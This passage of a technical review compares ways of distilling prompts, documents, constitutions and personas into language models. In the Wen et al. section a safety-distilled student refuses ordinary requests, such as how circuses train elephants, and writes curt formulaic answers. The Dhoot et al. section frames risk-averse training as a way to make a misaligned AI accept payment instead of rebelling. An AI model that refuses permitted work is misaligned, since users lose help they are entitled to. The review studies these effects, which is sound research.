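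## Experiments that measure accuracy on tasks and facts

Training on text sampled from the teacher should produce the same student as matching the teacher's logits if the amount of text is unlimited. Kujanpää and colleagues compared the two methods with limited text, using documents as the context. They counted how many questions about the documents the student answered correctly without the documents in its context.

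### Logit matching against sampled answers

The documents came from four collections of about 200 each: Amazon reviews, Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles and Reddit posts. The model under study wrote 30 training questions from the documents for every test question, without seeing the test questions. It then answered its own questions with the document in its context. Each student started as a copy of the teacher, and training changed only a LoRA adapter, a set of weights added to the original ones. One student trained on the sampled text of the answers, and another trained with forward KL over the whole vocabulary. A Llama model graded the results, and a manual check found that about 2% of its grades were clearly wrong.

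With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, logit matching averaged 88.4% across the four collections and sampled text averaged 80.7%. Logit matching also led on every collection with Qwen models of 3 and 14 billion parameters. But the two methods also used different sampling temperatures for the training answers, 1.5 for logit matching and 0.25 for sampled text. Further runs with the Llama model separate the effect of the method from that of the sampling temperature. The second column below gives the temperature that training applied to the teacher's and student's probabilities before comparing them. A value of 2 makes unlikely tokens count for more.

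| Loss | Temperature of the compared probabilities | Accuracy, answers sampled at 0.25 | Accuracy, answers sampled at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | – | 80.7% | 78.3% |
| Forward KL | 2 | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Forward KL | 1 | – | 86.8% |
| Reverse KL | 2 | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 79.6% | 81.3% |

(Averages over the four collections.)

When answers are sampled at the same temperature, the forward KL student scores 6.6 points higher than the sampled-text student at the lower temperature and about 10 points higher at the higher one. This isolates the effect of the loss fairly well. However, the theory describes sampling at a temperature of 1, where the average target is exactly the teacher's distribution, and neither sampled-text student trained on answers drawn at that temperature. Some of the gap may therefore come from sharpened or flattened targets.

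Sampling noise probably explains much of the remaining gap, since the gap shrinks as data grows. On the New York Times articles, with 5 training questions per test question, logit matching scored 83.0% and sampled text 72.4%. With 200, the scores were 96.8% and 93.3%. Sampled text needed about ten times as many questions to reach the same accuracy. Repetition may also have hurt sampled text, because the main Llama runs made about ten passes over the data, enough for a student to start memorising particular wordings.

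The table also compares the two directions of KL on the same hot answers. At a temperature of 1, forward KL beats reverse KL by 5.5 points, and reverse KL beats training on the sampled tokens by only 3 points. Reverse KL is paired here with teacher text, the combination that looks weakest based on the gradients.

Changing which model wrote the answers had less effect than changing the loss. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote them and the original Llama model still supplied the probabilities, logit matching lost 1.3 points on average, while training on the Qwen model's answers as sampled text lost 3.8. Kujanpää and colleagues suggest that a student imitating a different model partly learns that model's style instead of the facts.

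The researchers also tested whether students could combine facts. Each HotpotQA question needs information from two paragraphs, while each training question covered only one. The Llama student scored 70.0% with logit matching and 63.3% with sampled text, against 53.0% for the untrained model. The researchers interpreted the higher score with logit matching as deeper assimilation of the knowledge. But the 6.7-point gap between the two methods is about as large as their gap on direct questions, so the logit-matching student may have remembered more facts without being better at combining them.

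Both students lost some general ability. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the original model averaged 38.3%, the logit-matching student 34.0% and the sampled-text student 31.9%. The researchers then filled half of each training batch with ordinary instructions unrelated to the documents, and trained the student to match the original model on those. This raised the logit-matching student's average to 37.2% and lowered its score on any of the document collections by at most 1.2 points. Changing the generation prompts therefore recovered 3.2 points, compared with 2.1 from switching from sampled text to logit matching.

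### System prompts and the student's own text

Ye and colleagues compared students trained on the teacher's text with students trained on text they generated themselves. The contexts in the study included two automatically optimised system prompts, one for multiple-choice medical questions and one for judging whether a text is offensive or hateful (which they call the safety task). In the runs below, the teacher was a frozen model the same size as the student.

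| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

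The on-policy student leads in five of six rows. It learned from its own text with reverse KL, while the off-policy student learned from teacher text with forward KL, so either the text source or the loss could be responsible for the gap.

Four of the six gaps are also small, at 2.4 points or less. Each test had 500 questions, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 2 steps of a 50-step run and reported the average of the three that scored best on the test questions. That inflates every trained score, and more so when a run fluctuates. On-policy training was the steadier of the two methods, so the selection may have raised the other method's scores more.

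The students also beat the prompted model in every row. For Llama-3.2-3B on the safety task, the lead is almost 14 points, more than a lucky choice of checkpoints could plausibly explain. A perfect copy of the teacher would get the same score as the teacher, so these students did not learn to copy it exactly. The gain did not come from labels, because the teacher's system prompt contained no correct answers to these questions. It may have come from the format of the answers. The unprompted model scored 30.7%, far below what guessing would usually score on a yes-or-no task, which suggests that many of its responses contained no readable verdict. The safety prompt specifies how to mark the verdict, and 50 steps of training may have taught the student to do this more consistently than the prompted teacher did.

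In another set of experiments, the context was a list of lessons that a model had written after attempting maths problems or simple games. On 1,000 maths problems, the on-policy student averaged 79.7% and the off-policy student 78.5%. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the students scored 53.9% and 51.6% with the best lists, a difference of three games out of 128. Here the researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy.

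To measure forgetting, Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 3-billion-parameter one, then tested the student on medical questions. The on-policy student roughly kept its original accuracy and scored about 4 points higher than the off-policy one. They also tested general instruction following in students that had learned Frozen Lake, a grid game. The on-policy student scored 67.1% and the off-policy student 65.1%, compared with 67.3% before training. After maths training, the difference was only half a point. In these comparisons too, the on-policy and off-policy methods differ in both the training text and the divergence.

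One comparison isolates the choice of teacher. The on-policy student reached 53.9% on Sokoban with a frozen teacher and 18.8% when its own current weights served as the teacher. With the medical prompt, the scores were 56.8% and 50.0%, respectively. A teacher that shares the student's weights changes with every update, so an error in the student can enter the targets for the next step. Ye and colleagues report that runs with such a teacher sometimes diverged.

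### New facts in direct and indirect questions

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's worked response to each question as context and trained the student on-policy. Their derivation uses reverse KL, but they report that forward KL worked best in practice.

The experiment on facts used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. The teacher, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, saw both the article and GPT-5's answer. The fine-tuning baseline was trained directly on GPT-5's questions and answers. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, tested whether the students could use a fact without a direct reference to it.

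| Model | Direct, every detail right | Direct, partial answers allowed | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5's answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |

Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce particular answers without reliably connecting the facts to the rest of its knowledge. The 18-point gap on indirect questions is the best evidence in these experiments that a method can teach a model more than the wording it was trained on. It is less clear how much worse fine-tuning did on indirect questions than on direct ones, because its 80% on indirect questions is 15 points below its lenient score on direct questions but equal to its strict score.

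The gap also cannot be attributed to on-policy training alone. The baseline learned from single observed tokens in text written by GPT-5, while the other student learned from full probabilities on text it generated itself. The baseline was also not context distillation, since it imitated GPT-5 rather than the same model with an article in its prompt.

A further experiment kept the on-policy training and changed only what the teacher was given. When the teacher had both the article and GPT-5's answer, the student got every detail right on 89% of direct questions. When the teacher had only the article, the student scored 75%, below the 80% from ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5's answers. So on-policy training did not beat imitating a stronger model's good answers when the context was just a document, as in the work of Kujanpää and colleagues.

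Shenfeld and colleagues isolated the effect of the training text's source more closely on a different task, choosing the right call to a software tool. They trained one student on responses sampled from the demonstration-conditioned teacher and another with a KL loss on a fixed set of those responses. Both did better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the on-policy student, which is direct evidence for on-policy training with a prompted teacher. The on-policy student may also have benefited from a teacher that improved during training, since the main method's teacher was a running average of the student's weights. Text written in advance cannot reflect that improvement.

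They found that the running average worked better than a frozen teacher, which was stable but limited the student's improvement, and better than the student's current weights, which made training unstable. This is consistent with the Sokoban result on self-updating teachers. For context distillation, the running average has a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. The target is no longer the original model with its prompt, so a student can improve at the task while it and its teacher both drift away from the behaviour that the developer wrote the prompt to produce.

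The method also needs a teacher that makes good use of its context. On science questions, a 14-billion-parameter student beat fine-tuning by 7 points and a 7-billion-parameter student beat it by 4, but a 3-billion-parameter student did worse than fine-tuning. The researchers also had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning, as one would expect when the student almost never produces the new behaviour on its own.

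### Is the on-policy advantage general?

Piskorz and colleagues varied the text, the KL direction and the learning rate independently. Their main runs used Llama models on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They ran each combination for 150 steps with three random seeds.

Averaged over the three tasks, the best on-policy setting reached 72% accuracy and the best off-policy setting 73%. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% regardless of which model wrote the text and which of two learning rates was used, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The broad pattern held in a second model family and when the researchers estimated the divergences from single tokens. Removing the cap on gradient size made reverse KL much worse, and on-policy training still had no consistent lead.

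Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the text had much less effect. With forward KL, the lower rate preserved general ability without reducing accuracy on the task.

This weakens the usual explanation for the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues observed. After training on science questions, their fine-tuned model's average on six general benchmarks fell from 65.5% to 53.4%, while the on-policy student stayed at 64.5%. The researchers tried several learning rates for each method and kept the model that did best on the new task. If fine-tuning needed a higher rate to do well on that task, selecting models this way would also have made it forget more. Another difference is that the fine-tuned model trained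 on answers from GPT-4o, whereas the on-policy student trained on its own text.

Piskorz and colleagues found one setting that favoured student text under both divergences. When students that had learned Countdown with three numbers were tested on a harder version with four, those trained on more student-like text scored 10 to 15 points higher. This lead did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, after which some off-policy students that had started near zero scored highest. On-policy reverse KL also scored best on longer maths solutions, where the teacher's solutions averaged 622 tokens, but each condition had only one run and checkpoints were chosen using test results.

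In all these comparisons, the teacher was a separate, usually larger model with extra training on the kind of task being tested, so the results apply to context distillation only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for forward KL, because a teacher and student that differ only in a prompt often write similar text, and the bound implies that similar text gives similar forward-KL updates. The analogy is weaker when the prompt changes the response from its first word, because the two models' texts then have little in common.

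The advantage on harder puzzles raises the question of how much a student inherits when the test goes beyond its training range. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, examined this for teachers that had improved through reinforcement learning. They first pretrained a small model on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations. A teacher then learned problems of 11 to 14 operations by reinforcement learning, and an on-policy student with the same starting weights learned from the teacher on the same problems. They measured the share of the teacher's improvement that reached the student:

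$$\text{share transferred}=\frac{s_{\text{student}}-s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{teacher}}-s_{\text{base}}}$$

where $s$ is accuracy. If the base model scored 20%, the teacher 70% and the student 60%, the share would be 80%. On problems of 11 to 14 operations it was 93–96%. On problems of 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained on, it was 76–86%. The teacher had generalised further than its student, even though the two shared their starting weights and their training problems.

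With larger models, the students' scores fell on harder tests. Qwen3-8B students that learned from specialised maths teachers reached 97% of the teachers' scores on easier benchmarks, but scored an average of 8.6 points below the original model on harder ones. The teachers had fallen by 11.4 points, so copying them could be enough to lower a student's score. The grouping of the benchmarks also exaggerates the contrast, because Wang and colleagues counted a benchmark as within the training distribution if every specialised teacher kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, which puts the benchmarks with the largest losses in the other group.

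Qwen3-32B gives a fairer test as a teacher because it outperformed the original 8-billion-parameter model on most benchmarks, including hard ones. Students that learned from it on narrow sets of maths problems matched the teacher almost exactly on the easier benchmarks but fell about 3 points below the original model on the harder ones. Replacing a tenth of one narrow set with problems from a broader collection produced a student that beat the original model on all five benchmarks. The teacher and the on-policy reverse-KL loss stayed the same, so this comparison tests the generation prompts. However, the broader problems may also have made the training data more similar to the harder benchmarks.

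Another change to the prompts helped even with a specialised teacher. The researchers mixed in coding problems on which the student had to match the original model, much as Kujanpää and colleagues had done with unrelated instructions. Compared with distillation alone, this improved five of eight scores outside the training task and lowered accuracy on the training task by 0.18 points.

Wang and colleagues compared their students with models trained by reinforcement learning, not with off-policy students, so training on teacher text could cause the same losses in ability. Their results do rule out the idea that training on a student's own text is enough to transfer a teacher's wider abilities. When the problem set was fixed, even a nearly perfect match with the teacher on that set did not determine how the student performed on harder tests, which is consistent with the theory.

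### What a correct answer can reveal

Accuracy is a good measure when the context consists of facts. The point of distilling an article about an earthquake is to let the model answer questions about it later. Indirect questions and questions that combine two paragraphs are unlike the training inputs, so success on them shows that the student learned more than a set of sampled answers. The experiments on documents show transfer beyond surface output in this limited sense, and more of it when the student learns from full probabilities.

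Most system prompts specify how to answer, which accuracy measures poorly. The medical prompt that Ye and colleagues distilled instructs the model to give a clear explanation that cites medical principles. Their safety prompt instructs it to separate opinion from fact, consider emotional tone and weigh opposing viewpoints. The reported scores count only the chosen letter or the yes-or-no verdict, so a student could score perfectly with no explanation, or with one that ignores every other instruction.

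A teacher and a student can get the same score and still behave differently. If each answers 75% of the questions correctly but they miss different ones, they disagree on half of the test. Comparing their answers question by question would reveal this disagreement, which the average scores hide, and would show whether the student repeats the teacher's errors.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that their students sometimes opened with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text, because the teacher opened that way. This habit did not show up in the accuracy scores. Leaving the first few tokens of each response out of the loss suppressed it without harming accuracy. The same fix could do damage if the prompt were about candour. In the railway example, an answer that opens with "The" differs from one that opens with "I'm not certain, but" almost entirely in those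 first few tokens, and a student that never learned them could still give the right year.

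## Experiments that distil a constitution, a persona or an identity

Some contexts describe what a model should be like, and the model has to infer what to do. A constitution lists values and principles, a persona is a character to play, and an identity can be as short as a name. None of these has a set of correct answers, so these experiments test for dispositions more directly than accuracy scores do.

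### From safety prompts to nonsense questions

*Dense, on-policy, or both?* (Kirkby and O'Neill, 2026) compares five ways of training a constitution into a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Kirkby and O'Neill work at Baseten, which sells infrastructure for training and running models. They used a shortened version of the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and gave it only to a teacher or a judge, never to the student.

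The training prompts were safety questions about subjects such as violence and privacy. The test questions came from BullshitBench, a collection of questions that make no sense. One question assumes that developers' acceptance of AI code suggestions, now at 64% and rising 8 points a quarter, will reach 100%, and asks how to restructure code review when it does. A model that had absorbed the constitution's commitment to honesty should object to the premise. Kirkby and O'Neill tested on 50 such questions and on another 50 that they had rewritten to make sense, to catch any model that had learned to object to everything.

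| Method | Who writes the training text | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation | Student | Teacher's log-probability minus the student's, for each token |
| Off-policy self-distillation | Teacher | The same difference |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | One score per response, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Off-policy iterative fine-tuning | Original model, revising after criticism from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sampled text |
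| On-policy iterative fine-tuning | Original model, revising after its own criticism | Sampled text |

Only on-policy self-distillation rejected nonsense better than the original model, and it did so without refusing the sensible questions. The methods were similarly helpful on the sensible questions, except for off-policy iterative fine-tuning.

This result is striking for a student trained only on safety prompts, but the study is small. It used one base model and 50 questions, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The two versions of iterative fine-tuning also differ in the source of their critiques, and both use data generated in advance, so neither is strictly on-policy.

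The off-policy self-distillation arm is an odd stand-in for distillation on teacher text. It kept the on-policy objective and changed only the author of the responses. Suppose the teacher happens to open the railway answer with "The". Ordinary fine-tuning would make the student more likely to do the same. This objective makes it less likely, because the student already gives "The" a probability of 0.80 and the teacher only 0.25. If the update is a plain policy gradient, its average push on a token's logit is

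$$p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_\theta(v)}-p_\theta(v)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T\|p_\theta)$$

whereas forward KL would give $p_T(v)-p_\theta(v)$. The push is zero when the models agree, so the objective has a sensible target. But it is weak at removing behaviour. Take a behaviour that the student shows half the time and the prompt rules out. The downward push is about 0.35, against 0.5 for forward KL and 3.5 for reverse KL on the student's own text. Answering a nonsense question as if it made sense is arguably a behaviour of that kind. The failure of this arm therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, or matching its logits on them, would have failed too.

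Kirkby and O'Neill conclude that training on on-policy text generalised beyond its prompts when the alternatives they tried did not, though at one point they go further and say such text is clearly a requirement. They say the experiment does not show whether the model learned anything like a principle. They also ask whether the advantage survives when teacher and student write similar text, as they usually do in context distillation.

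Han (2026) reports a similar result in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. An on-policy version of consistency training beat supervised fine-tuning on safety awareness in two of three models and tied on the third. It also largely avoided the capability losses that fine-tuning caused, which included a 28-point drop on a maths benchmark.

### Risk aversion in an unfamiliar format

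All five Baseten arms used the same constitution, so they cannot show whether its content mattered. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) varied the content. The researchers wanted models that are cautious with resources, on the theory that a misaligned AI with this trait would accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than gamble on rebellion.

The constitution specified a degree of caution, through a utility function for wealth $x$:

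$$u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$$

An agent with these preferences values a coin flip for $100 at about $38. It takes a sure $40 over the flip, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

Each student trained for 500 steps on its own responses to 960 open-ended prompts, such as whether to leave a stable job for a riskier one with a 20% raise. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution in its system prompt, and the loss was reverse KL estimated from the sampled token. The main test used menus of gambles with explicit probabilities, a format excluded from the training prompts. The scores below are the share of menus on which a model chose the option the utility function favours.

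| Model | No constitution | Teacher, with constitution | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 87.3% | 85.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 84.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 85.8% | 39.3% |

(For each model, the best of twelve constitutions, which Dhoot and colleagues selected on this same test.)

The Gemma students showed nearly the whole effect of the prompt in a format they had not trained on. The result depended on the content of the constitution. When the researchers ran the same procedure on Gemma-4-31B with a risk-seeking constitution, the average score fell from 13.8% to 3%. With an unrelated persona, it was 19%.

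The Qwen students are harder to interpret. They fell far short of their teachers, and the larger one showed much weaker transfer than the larger Gemma student even though it ended training closer to its teacher on the training prompts, with a reverse KL of about 0.012 per token against 0.021. The Qwen models may have started closer to their teachers on these prompts. Summed over a whole response, even the smaller loss is too large for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything.

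When the researchers changed the format again, the same Qwen students averaged 90% and 95% on four variants, ahead of their own prompted teachers. The variants included a decision buried in a longer document and one made through a tool call. Models trained on worked answers to the menus averaged between 46% and 57%. The Qwen students may have done worse on the menu test because its system prompt required minimal reasoning and a bare answer, while the variants had no system prompt. If so, the students had the tendency, but the test instructions suppressed it.

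The larger Gemma student was instead overcautious on every item that tested the exact degree of risk aversion, and it answered those items without calculating. On another set of bets that the constitution favours taking, its acceptance rate fell from 82.0% to 61.5%. When the menus were about saving lives, it scored 14.7%, the same as the untrained model. It had learned a real disposition to prefer safe options with money, but a cruder one than the constitution describes. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards over delayed ones, an unintended change.

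The wording of the constitution also mattered. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than more specific procedures, such as those beginning "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Adding worked examples generally didn't help. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that a statement of identity is evidence about the whole character, while a rule applies only to the situation it describes.

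None of their comparisons isolates the effect of the training text's source, because the alternatives to on-policy distillation trained on worked answers or preference pairs in the menu format, not on responses from the constitution-prompted teacher.

### A teacher that refuses too much

In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with almost the same recipe as Baseten's successful arm but got a much worse result. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images and text, and the teacher was the same model given a safety constitution. The student trained on its own responses with reverse KL.

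Safety improved from 68.6% to 99.5% on one benchmark. But on another, where judges compared the student's answers with the original model's, the student won only 25% of the time on helpfulness (50% would mean no change). Its answers became short and formulaic. For example, when asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods, including the cruel ones, and explained why they are widely condemned, while the student began by saying that it couldn't help.

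Much of this contraction came from the student copying its teacher faithfully, because the teacher also wrote shorter, less varied and more cautious answers when the constitution was in its prompt. The student copied phrases from the constitution no more than other variants did, so it was following the teacher's general manner. Wen and colleagues argue that reverse KL then made the contraction worse. In their geometric model, safety and expressiveness are partly opposed directions, so pushing the student toward one moves it away from the other. The model describes the collapse, but they assume the opposition that produces it.

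A partial test of KL direction added forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain. Helpfulness recovered to 45.9%, but the safety gains mostly disappeared. On the benchmark where the first student had scored 99.5%, this student scored 68.5%, no better than the original model. The direction of the KL seems to matter more here than it did for task accuracy, but adding a second loss also changes the overall strength of training, which may explain some of the difference.

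Wen and colleagues got better results by changing the teacher. They first fine-tuned it, with the constitution in its context, on a mixture of its own original answers and safer answers from stronger models that the base model had rewritten. Students of this teacher won 77.8% of comparisons on safety and 81.3% on helpfulness. Some of that improvement must come from the stronger models' answers, and the second stage also differed from plain on-policy distillation by crediting each token for the teacher's scores on later tokens.

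This result is not directly comparable with Baseten's finding of no false refusals, because Baseten's check contained no safety-related questions, and those are where Wen and colleagues found the damage. The two constitutions also differ. Kirkby and O'Neill describe theirs as more helpful than the original, while the one Wen and colleagues used sorts requests by risk and prescribes how to respond to each kind.

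### Characters in long conversations

Fictional characters are easier to check than lists of virtues, because a character profile contains facts and habits. In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a profile of about 2,000 tokens and the student a summary of about 100. The full profile of Sherlock Holmes includes his deliberate ignorance of astronomy and his fondness for rhetorical questions, while the summary covers little more than his brilliance, arrogance and address. Because the student always has the summary in context, it learns only the rest of the profile through distillation.

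Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, using a running average of the student's weights as the teacher. The loss at each token combined forward and reverse KL, with more weight on reverse KL where the teacher was confident and more on forward KL where it was not. They also mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on curated dialogues and used GPT-5.1 to discard responses that were badly out of character.

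| Method | CharacterBench (1–5) | Internalisation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on dialogues | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Off-policy distillation from a 72B teacher | 3.27 | 0.77 |
| Full method, but on off-policy text | 3.29 | – |
| Full method, forward KL only | 3.37 | 0.82 |
| Full method, reverse KL only | 3.38 | 0.80 |
| Full method | 3.51 | 0.86 |

The comparison with the 72-billion-parameter teacher changes the teacher, the loss and the text together. The third row gives a better estimate of the value of on-policy text, 0.22 points, because it keeps the rest of the method the same. Choosing forward or reverse KL throughout made almost no difference. Blending them added 0.13 or 0.14 points, but each figure comes from a single training run, and Xu and colleagues advise caution about small gaps.

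On-policy text helped more as conversations grew longer, as expected from the compounding-error argument. Between 10 and 60 turns, a separate consistency score fell by 5.2 points for the full method, 16.5 for off-policy distillation and 22.0 for fine-tuning.

The internalisation ratio divides a model's score with the summary by its score with the full profile. A model that scores 3 with the summary and 4 with the profile has a ratio of 0.75. The closer the ratio is to 1, the less the model needs the information missing from the summary. But the ratio can also rise because the model has become worse at using the profile, and a model that ignored its profile would have a ratio of 1. If the ratios in the table use the CharacterBench averages, they imply full-profile scores of about 4.2 for fine-tuning and 4.1 for the full method, so most of the improvement would come from higher scores with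 the summary.

The results are good evidence that the student learned a transferable disposition, but weaker evidence that it stored what the long profiles contained. On characters that were absent from training but came from familiar genres, the full method scored 3.44 and fine-tuning 2.93, the same 0.51 gap as in the main results. The student cannot have absorbed profiles that its teacher never saw, so most of its advantage looks like a general skill at playing a character consistently from a short description.

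### A name the student never says

The gradient of reverse KL nearly vanishes for tokens that the student almost never writes, such as a new name. Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE-OPD*, tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model to call itself "EdgeRunner AI". The teacher was the same model given a paragraph stating this identity. After plain on-policy self-distillation, the student never used the name when asked questions such as "Who are you?".

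Their remedy has two parts. The first, guided rollouts, changes how the model writes its training responses:

1. For half of the responses, the current model writes with the identity paragraph in its prompt, so the name appears in the text. For the other half it writes without the paragraph.
2. The trainer removes the paragraph and computes the probability that the student, without it, gives to each token of the response.
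3. The teacher, with the paragraph, scores the same tokens.
4. The update raises tokens that the teacher finds likelier than the student does, and lowers the others.

The second part, the evidence mask, decides which tokens take part in that update. For each token $y_t$, the trainer runs the teacher twice, with the paragraph $r$ and without it, and takes the difference:

$$e_t=\log p_T(y_t\mid x,r,y_{<t})-\log p_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

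The loss includes only tokens with $e_t>0$. In "I am EdgeRunner AI", the paragraph might raise the probability of "Edge" from one in a million to 0.9, giving an $e_t$ of almost 14 (the numbers are invented). For "am", $e_t$ would be close to zero, so the token might be kept or dropped. A further penalty, the KL anchor, keeps the student near the original model.

| Variant | Uses the new name | Maths (AIME 2025) |
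|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 53.1% |
| Plain on-policy self-distillation | 0% | 51.7% |
| Guided rollouts only | 56.2%, 66.7% | 58.3%, 54.4% |
| Guided rollouts and mask | 58.3%, 54.2% | 57.5%, 55.0% |
| Guided rollouts, mask and anchor | 52.1%, 56.2% | 53.3%, 55.6% |

(Best score across saved checkpoints. Where there are two figures, the paragraph was in the system prompt for the first and in the user's message for the second.)

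All of the success came from guided rollouts. Every guided variant learned the name, and the mask did not make the student use it more often. A milder scheme, which weighted tokens by their evidence without dropping any, also scored zero when unguided and 62.5% when guided. Guiding one response in eight was enough. Guiding all of them did not improve naming further, and it lowered maths scores.

The mask is more useful for finding out which tokens teach the name. Lazaridis and colleagues trained separate students on different groups of tokens from guided responses. The student trained only on positive-evidence tokens used the name 50% of the time. Those trained only on negative-evidence tokens, or only on tokens with evidence close to zero, never used it and more often introduced themselves as Nemotron or as a generic assistant. The anchor helped with maths, where scores at matching checkpoints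 were about 6 points lower without it.

When the context was a worked solution to a maths problem, the same mask lowered the best AIME score from 53.1% to 39.2%, while training only on tokens with near-zero evidence reached 58.3%. A worked solution makes the answer to that problem more probable, which doesn't help with other problems. The evidence score identifies tokens that depend on the context, but whether they are worth learning depends on what the context contains.

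Lazaridis and colleagues regard guided rollouts as on-policy, since the current weights produce every response. But the model sees the context when it writes half of them, so guidance in effect replaces half of the student's text with teacher text. The update is also much like the one in Baseten's off-policy arm, where the model learned nothing measurable. The average push worked out above may explain why. For a behaviour that the student shows one time in a million and the teacher shows half the time, the push is about 6.6, compared with 0.5 for forward KL. The objective pushes strongly towards adding a token such as a name, but only weakly towards removing a habit.

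These runs used one model family and often one seed. The test also measures only a narrow behaviour, giving a name when asked. A model could learn to do this without taking on any of the military expertise that the same paragraph describes.

### Training on preferences between two responses

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote constitutions for eleven personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. Each constitution has about ten statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". In the first stage of their character-training pipeline, the teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its context. The student, a Llama, Qwen or Gemma model with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered the same prompts without it. This stage uses neither of the standard losses.

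Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the student to prefer the teacher's response $y^+$ to its own $y^-$:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $P_0$ is the student before training, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β was 0.1. DPO trains the student on the contrast between two whole responses, whereas training on sampled text would use only $y^+$. Logit matching would need the teacher's probabilities, which DPO does not use.

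Its target differs too. Suppose the trainer had unlimited pairs, with $y^+$ drawn from the teacher's distribution $P_T$ and $y^-$ from $P_0$. Given two responses, the odds that a particular one came from the teacher depend on the ratio $P_T/P_0$ for each. DPO fits those odds with β times the student's own log-ratios, so the loss is lowest when

$$P_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{P_T(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

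With β = 1, the optimal student matches the teacher. With β = 0.1, it raises the ratio between the teacher's probabilities and the original model's to the tenth power. If we treat the first token of the railway answer as the whole response, a teacher that opens with "I" 60% of the time would produce a student that almost always does so. Training stops well short of this optimum, and Maiya and colleagues also added a KL penalty for stability and a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses. Still, DPO pushes the student to exaggerate how the teacher differs from the original model, whereas logit matching would push it to copy the teacher. The student also learns GLM's habits along with the persona, because GLM, a different model, wrote the preferred responses.

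The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on text that the student wrote about itself after the first stage. The student answered ten reflective prompts, such as a request for a long encyclopaedia-style biography of itself, a thousand times each, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Lambert (2025), a co-author, reports in *Opening the black box of character training* that the constitution was in the prompt for this step. That makes this stage context distillation by training on sampled text, with prompts that ask about the character directly.

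To test the result under pressure, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the response. It succeeded most often, on average, with models that had gone through both stages. Models with only a system prompt often fell back into the manner of a generic assistant. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model had to continue it:

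| Stages completed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference training and self-reflection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

(F1 score of the classifier, where 1 is perfect.)

The second stage clearly helped, but it added both new text and more training, so a fair control would do the same amount of extra training on more ordinary conversations. The classifier also mostly detects manner, and Maiya and colleagues say their method changes manner more than content. If a sarcastic tone persists after the model is told to drop the act, training has changed more than surface output on familiar inputs, but this does not show that a model with a caring persona will act with care. Later researchers tested character-trained models on email tasks, which address that question more directly.

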